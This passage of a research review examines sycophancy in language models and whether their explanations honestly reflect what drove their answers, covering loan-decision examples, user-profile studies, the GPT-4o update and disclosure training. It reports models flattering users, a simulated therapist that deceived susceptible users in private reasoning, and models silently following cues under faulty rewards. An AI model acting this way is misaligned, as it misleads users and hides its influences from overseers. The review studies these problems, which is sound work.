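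$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature mattered to raters, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A single feature changed the probability by up to about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

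The feature combined the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, so it can't distinguish responses that reached the user's conclusion from responses that gave the user's reasons. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

A larger analysis suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weaker and more varied than the 2023 result implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They used three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had sampled:

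| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right, which is little cause for concern. Favouring it when the user was wrong is more worrying, and the datasets conflict on how often that happened. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries, raters chose it 2.3 points less often. So how much a model is rewarded for flattery may depend a lot on whose ratings its developer uses.

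A model might learn from justified agreement to agree with users even when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

The researchers trained a small model on scores from an automated judge, using grading instructions that another model had written. The instructions for "social harmony", for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with instructions that emphasised one of 20 such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how sycophancy can enter training without any human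 rater asking for it, but the effect was small.

### Answers, tone and reasons

If the loan officer mentions disliking the applicant's debts, the model might change its verdict to a rejection, keep its verdict and praise the officer's judgement, or keep its verdict and start citing the debts as a reason. Researchers have mostly measured the first two responses.

Several studies have found that models change their answers depending on the user. In the 2023 study, users who suggested a wrong answer but added that they were "really not sure" reduced one model's accuracy by up to 27%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten topics and found that their political stances also shifted with the user's terminology, premises and stated ideology. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) kept the question and response options identical and changed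 only the asker's politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separated users' stated opinions from their stated group identity, and found that both mattered less than a persona assigned to the model. These studies all examine the position a model takes, so a model that defended one position with different arguments for different readers could score as perfectly consistent.

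A model can change its tone without changing the substance of its answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from flattering the user, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. But a warmer tone can be harmful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training led to more wrong answers, especially when users had stated a belief.

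*FIGS* (2026), a test of longer conversations, sensibly distinguishes appeals for support from new evidence. If a user says "I need you to take my side", the model may acknowledge their frustration but should not reverse its judgement. It should reconsider when the user provides new evidence, and it fails the test if it refuses.

#### Scoring the reasoning separately

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how models' reasons change. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about images such as clocks, pathology slides and mathematical figures. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer. A panel of language models judged whether the reasoning and, separately, the final answer had changed to agree with the user.

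Models adopted the user's wrong answer in 17% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. They nearly always gave in to the user in both their reasoning and their answer, or in neither. The model that most often gave in during its reasoning but still answered correctly did so in 3.3% of cases, and in only 0.8% when the user objected after it had answered.

These figures don't show that models rarely change their reasons while keeping the same answer, because the test didn't measure the kind of change that matters here. The user proposed a wrong answer, not a different way of thinking about the question. The judges also looked for signs of giving in, so they would have had no reason to flag a model that swapped one sound reason for another. Loan decisions leave far more room for such swaps than reading a clock does.

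Islam and colleagues then took questions on which a model's answer had changed from correct to wrong under every kind of pressure they tried. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user interfered, left the user's claim in place, and asked for a final answer. This made 79.2% of the answers correct again on the maths problems, compared with 31.4% on the pathology slides.

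In maths, then, the reasoning that favoured the user mostly helped to produce the wrong answer rather than just justifying it afterwards. A reason that a model uses because it favours the user can therefore be a real cause of its answer. But an explanation that gives this reason is still incomplete if it leaves out the user's influence, as explanations often did in the cue tests.

Other studies describe what such reasoning looks like. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined the sentences that most strongly pushed one small model towards a user's wrong answer. It classed 41% of them as plausible but false reasoning and 22% as deferring to the user's suggestion. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that on subjective questions, sycophantic reasoning is mostly one-sided argument. A one-sided argument is harder for a reader to catch than a false statement, because every claim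 in it may be true.

### Memory and user profiles

To fit its reasons to a person, a model needs some information about what that person thinks. Many chatbots now store details about their users, and several studies have tested whether this makes the chatbots more likely to agree with them.

Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models either each student's conversations or a short memory profile based on them. The models responded to ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

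| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction influenced the models more than the information about the student did. After long conversations that contained nothing about the user, two of the models also became noticeably more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

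Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a better test of whether the match matters. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Putting that person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile made little difference. The total increase fell to 2.4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and maths separated the profile from the message.

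Information about a user can increase undeserved agreement, but some recent models barely react to it. These results also come from invented users and provocative messages, so they are poor estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is more useful for that. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained on invented relationship conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Other things had also changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new training data.

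#### Explanations of political policies

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students compared explanations written with and without their conversation history, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their political views.

The history had no significant effect on average. But when the model could guess a student's views very accurately, its explanations matched those views better, by a quarter to half a point, than when it could not guess them at all. Models that fit explanations to their readers would produce this result, but the prompt also let the model choose the policy. A conservative student might have received a conservative policy, or the same policy as everyone else with a conservative argument for it. If the researchers had named the policy,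 they would have nearly run the missing experiment.

### Training on users' own ratings

Williams and colleagues trained a simulated therapist on user ratings, and it learned to encourage harmful urges in the few users who rewarded it for doing so. To see how its reasoning differed between users, they showed a version of the model the same user twice, changing only the user's character traits so that the user seemed susceptible in one case and independent in the other.

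The model's advice and reasoning both changed. It found ways to present its harmful advice as good for the susceptible version of the user, even in cases the researchers had written to make this difficult. It often expressed a willingness to deceive users for that supposed benefit in its reasoning, but not in its messages to them. When the researchers confronted the model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit that it tailored its responses.

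Williams and colleagues speculate that the model absorbed the justifications it gave users and carried them over into its private reasoning. The user's traits were the only difference in the comparison, but a therapist who recommends drugs needs different reasons from one who warns against them, so the experiment can't show that the model would tailor its reasons while giving the same advice.

Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded the harmful advice, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy.

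#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

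An OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday, which took about a day.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and launched the update. That approval was a poor check for sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users.

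In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is good evidence that such feedback can contribute to sycophancy outside the laboratory, although several things changed at once and OpenAI described its diagnosis as early. Neither statement reports whether the model changed its reasons when its answers stayed the same.

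### Choosing among true reasons

Fitting reasons to the listener can be honest. A maths teacher might prove a theorem with a diagram for one pupil and with algebra for another. Neither pupil is worse off, because both want to know why the theorem is true, not how the teacher came to believe it.

Even when the question is about the world, a choice of true reasons can mislead if the speaker chooses them to please. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that picks the statement $\rho$ that will most increase the user's belief in the hypothesis $H^*$ they have just expressed:

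$$\rho = \arg\max_{\rho} \; p_{user}(H = H^* \mid \rho)$$

The statement may be true or invented, since the formula doesn't account for its truth. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial can become steadily more confident in something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gets a similar result for a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. The user treats each example as independent evidence and grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. For example, a loan officer with a hunch about Friday applications might hear only about Friday applicants who defaulted, and every case could be real. The teacher avoids this problem by choosing reasons that help the pupil understand, including ones the pupil won't like.

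A loan officer who asks why a model rejected an applicant wants to know what led to the decision. "The debts are high" may be true and easy for the officer to follow, but it answers the question only if the debts contributed to the rejection. If either lower debts or a longer employment history would have changed the decision, the model can fairly mention the debts to one officer and the employment history to another. Both explanations would be misleading if only the postcode affected the decision.

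Some developers want explanations to fit the user. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026), a paper on product recommendation systems, treats a factually correct explanation as a failure if it doesn't fit the user's interests, and proposes a method to prevent this. For example, a shop might tell a customer that it recommended a tent because they like hiking. This explanation is personal, but it is faithful only if the customer's interest in hiking led to the recommendation, and not if the shop recommended the tent because it had too many in stock.

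## How can a matching explanation be tested?

A loan officer can test a model's explanations without seeing inside the model, by changing the question and checking how the answer changes. Developers can run the same kind of check thousands of times during training and reward the model for disclosing what influenced its answers. This training works well for the influences the developers thought to include, but much less well for others.

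### Checks a user can run

The simplest precaution is for the officer to ask the model before giving an opinion, since a match means very little if the model had already been given the officer's opinion. The question shouldn't hint at the opinion either, as "are these debts too high?" does. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off also helps, since some chatbots agree more readily when they have a profile of the user. The officer should still pass on facts, such as a recent job loss, because withholding them would make the answer worse.

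Withholding an opinion makes it harder for the model to match it, but doesn't show whether the model would have done so. The officer can test this by stating opposite opinions in separate conversations. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works better than leaving the opinion out. Suppose the model rejects when the officer leans towards rejection, and also when the officer gives no opinion. The model may have ignored the officer's opinion, or it may have followed it and happened to reach the answer it would have given anyway. If the model approves once the officer leans towards approval, the officer's opinion evidently can decide the answer.

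One officer can also run the earlier two-officer test alone, by saying in one conversation that debts matter most and in another that steady work does, then checking whether the reasons change to match while the verdict stays the same. Each version needs several runs because identical inputs can produce different answers and explanations, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. Five runs with no stated opinion and five with each opinion take 15 queries per application, which is practical for an audit but not for every decision.

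The officer can also ask what change in the facts would reverse the answer, then make that change and submit the application again in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using simplified records about people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. On the income records, an average of 97% of the models' suggested changes reversed the prediction. But many suggestions were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the biggest house the data allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That suggestion is uninformative because anyone would expect such a house to be expensive.

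When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income records fell to 36%. The models usually changed too little. Randomness explains few of these failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91% of its failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question. Newer models may do better, but the stronger models in the study had no clear advantage.

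A model might predict that it would approve a loan if the applicant had no debts and twice the income, which is probably true but useless. A prediction that it would approve the loan if the debts were £2,000 lower would be useful but is quite likely to be wrong. To find out, the loan officer has to change the application and run the model again, and should give little weight to a correct prediction about a drastic change.

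### Removing the stated reason

A bank could run a larger version of this test. Suppose it collects 100 explanations that cited the debts after the officer had said the debts were a worry, and another 100 that cited the debts when the officer had said nothing. It then removes the debts from each application and asks the model again. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the officer said | Explanations citing the debts | Answers that change without the debts |
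|---|---|---|
| The debts are a worry | 100 | 15 |
| Nothing | 100 | 60 |

The debts determined the answer four times as often when the model brought them up unprompted. With 100 cases in each group, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

We can assume that the first group contains two kinds of explanation. The model would have given some of them anyway, and 60% of those pass the test. It gave the rest only to match the officer, and none of those pass. On these assumptions, 25 explanations are of the first kind, because 60% of 25 is 15, and the other 75 were given to match. If 5% of answers change on any rerun, the estimate of matching explanations rises from 75 to about 82. The bank could check that rate by altering something irrelevant, such as the reference number.

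But the gap doesn't prove tailoring. Several factors may each be enough for a rejection, so if an applicant has high debts and a recent default, removing the debts may change nothing even though they were a real reason. Officers may also be more likely to voice a worry about applications with several problems, which would make the first group pass less often even without tailoring. The bank can reduce these problems by removing the default as well as the debts, and by choosing at random which applications come with an opinion.

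Even then, the model may mention the debts because the officer asked about them. They could be a minor factor that it would otherwise have left out, and citing a minor factor isn't the same as inventing one. The officer's message could also keep the answer from changing. If the officer sounded ready to reject, the model might keep rejecting regardless of the debts. Its explanation would then be misleading in a different way, by leaving out the officer's influence.

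Removing a factor can also make a case unrealistic. If the debts on an application are left blank, a model might reject it only because the form is incomplete. Changing the debts to zero makes no sense if the applicant still has a monthly mortgage payment. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that one earlier method of editing cases produced medically inconsistent breast cancer records. Its own tests compare real records that differ in one or two features, which keeps the cases realistic and can show how factors work together. But when two features differ, the comparison can't show which of them changed the answer.

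### Predicting the model's other answers

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a broader test called *counterfactual simulatability*, which asks whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers' main score, precision, is how often such predictions are right:

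$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{altered questions the reader predicts correctly}}{\text{altered questions the explanation implies an answer to}}$$

In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly would not be hard to find. The first explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would find the inconsistency only by asking the second question.

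Precision averaged about 80% on yes/no questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly better than a justification written after it. People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although the correlation between different raters' scores was about 0.38. Each explanation's precision was based on only a handful of altered questions, which would weaken any correlation, but probably not to nearly zero.

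Raters who picked the most plausible explanation would not have been picking the most predictive one. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on human approval may not fix the problem, but they did not train a model to test this.

A model could raise its precision by giving explanations that imply very little. For example, "I considered the whole application" implies no answer to any other question, so it can't lead to a wrong prediction. To guard against this, the researchers also measured generality, the variety of questions an explanation covers. General explanations were neither more nor less precise than narrow ones.

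#### What the explanation adds

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret alone, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without the explanation. Later studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore have the reader predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the difference into a share of the possible improvement:

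$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a reader is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, with five other language models as readers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain some information about how they decide, beyond general knowledge of the subject.

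However, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

On the income records, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the important factors, and were not hiding social bias. The cases contained no user's opinion, so they can't show whether explanations become less informative when a model could please the user by agreeing. Running the test with and without a stated opinion would show this.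 If the gain was smaller with the opinion, that would suggest that the explanations reflected the user's view more and the model's own criteria less.

### Training a model to say what moved it

Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about causes, which mostly discouraged their model from using the forbidden cue. Other researchers have instead trained models to disclose their use of a cue.

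Turpin and colleagues looked for cases where Llama 3.1 8B had changed its answer because of a cue but had not mentioned the cue in its reasoning. They had a stronger model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, then trained Llama on the edited text for two types of cue. The rate at which Llama acknowledged five other types rose from 8% to 43%.

They then trained the model again with a deliberately faulty reward, which it received for following cues to wrong answers. This resembles approval training in which raters reward agreement without noticing that the answer is wrong. For comparison, they gave the same training to the original model and to one they had first trained to ignore cues.

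| Training before the faulty reward | Acknowledgement rate afterwards | Responses that followed a cue without saying so |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| To acknowledge cues | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. Training had made one of them disclose when a cue led it to a wrong answer, but it hadn't made the answers any better. The model trained to ignore cues went back to using them once the faulty reward favoured them, and it hardly ever mentioned doing so. Before that reward was introduced, this training had looked like the best option, with only 2.5% of responses following a cue silently. A developer who trains sycophancy out of a model may therefore find it harder to spot if later training brings it back.

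The acknowledgements also became less informative. At first, most named both the answer the cue favoured and the one the model would otherwise have given. After the faulty reward, most said only that there was a hint. The model also came to acknowledge cues nearly every time. This was accurate because the model nearly always followed them, but an officer who got the same admission with every decision would learn nothing from it. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 70% after the first stage of training. After the faulty reward, it was 63%, compared with 65% for the model that skipped the first stage.

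If developers penalise a model for the admissions, it may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Turpin and colleagues advise against such penalties for this reason, citing earlier experiments.

#### Rewarding accurate disclosure

Cheah and colleagues, whose reward pays a model for mentioning an insertion only when it changed the answer, also tested whether models can recognise such influences at all. They trained the same two models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but still failed to mention the influence when they explained their answers. Being able to detect an influence is evidently not enough to make a model disclose it. (The paper gives identical scores for detecting a user's influence and for disclosing it, 0.664 and 0.607 for the two models, so one pair may be a copying error.)

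The reward for disclosure also has weaknesses. The scoring only checks for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation can pass by repeating "secretly" without saying that the word mattered. The researchers found no clear increase in how much of the question the trained models copied into their explanations. But the explanations got shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to wrongly mention an insertion, and it also gives an officer less to check.

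The improvement may be partly an illusion. Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to label which insertions mattered and didn't update those labels during training, so some of the gain could come from the model's answers shifting to fit the old labels. They also didn't measure whether the models became less accurate at the tasks.

#### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

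In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained larger models directly on simulatability. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and answer to a question that contains a cue, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that makes this prediction correct. When the reasoning misleads the second model, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and then learns from the new version.

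One question concerned a woman who ate a doughnut her husband was saving, and the user suggested that this was morally acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It gave the same sycophantic answer as before, but a reader could now see from its reasoning that it was deferring to the user.

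On one set of logic problems, the second model went from identifying 12% of influenced answers from the reasoning to identifying 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. This is a strong result for the kinds of cues used in training, and much of the improvement carried over to new cues and subjects. When the altered questions were more varied and contained no cue, the improvement was only about 2 percentage points. Training on one type of question, with or without cues, did not help with the other.

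The method also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On a score that counts both missed influences and false alarms, Qwen3-235B improved from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. If this carries over to loans, an officer who said "surely you wouldn't reject this one" might still get an approval that didn't mention the remark.

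Another experiment suggests why varied questions are harder. Hase and Potts left the cue out of the original question and put it only in the altered one. The model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen, and it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. A model can learn to report an opinion that appears in the question, but it has no obvious way to list everything that might have changed its answer.

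A model could exploit this reward by changing its answers instead of its explanations. On two of the four datasets with varied questions, the second model's predictions improved mainly because the first model's answers had become easier to predict, even when the second model didn't see the reasoning. The reward is also largest when disclosure corrects a wrong prediction, which usually happens only if the model has followed a cue. Too large a bonus therefore led models to follow cues more often, and the researchers chose its size partly to prevent this.

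Accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points. Training took two hours to reach a score of 78% with rewriting, and more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone. A small version of the experiment costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours.

### Whether one improvement brings others

Each of these methods trains on one measure of faithfulness. If the measures capture the same property, a model that improves on one should improve on the others. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposed checking this by training on one kind of explanation and testing on others.

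*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring one. They then tested the trained model on the other measures.

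Four of the measures are versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests, which cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake, paraphrase part of it or replace it with meaningless symbols. Training on one of these measures improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, or about two thirds overall. If the measures were unrelated, this would happen about half the time by chance.

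In the worst combination, training on inserted mistakes made results on paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes some sense, because an answer should change when its reasoning contains a new mistake but not when the reasoning is only reworded. A model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its reasoning may also react to changes that shouldn't matter.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this study, says that gains on one of these measures do not usually transfer to the others. Most comparisons did improve, so the counts better support a weaker claim, that gains often fail to transfer and a good score on one measure is a poor guide to the others.

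Another measure transferred better. It removes the model's knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. Training on it improved scores on the measures that alter the input or the reasoning in 47 of 55 comparisons. But it requires access to the model's parameters, which a bank that rents a model doesn't have. It also tests only what the reasoning mentions, so it can't show whether a postcode affected the answer if the reasoning leaves the postcode out.

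This training raised accuracy on the science questions and barely changed it on the logic ones. The main drawback is computing time. Most of the measures were too slow to calculate during training, so Sun and colleagues had to score the chains of thought beforehand.

They left out the cue test because its results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement, so it is unclear whether a model trained to admit following a user's opinion would also improve on these other measures. A developer who trains on one test should check the result with a different one, preferably one that changes a factor the training did not involve.
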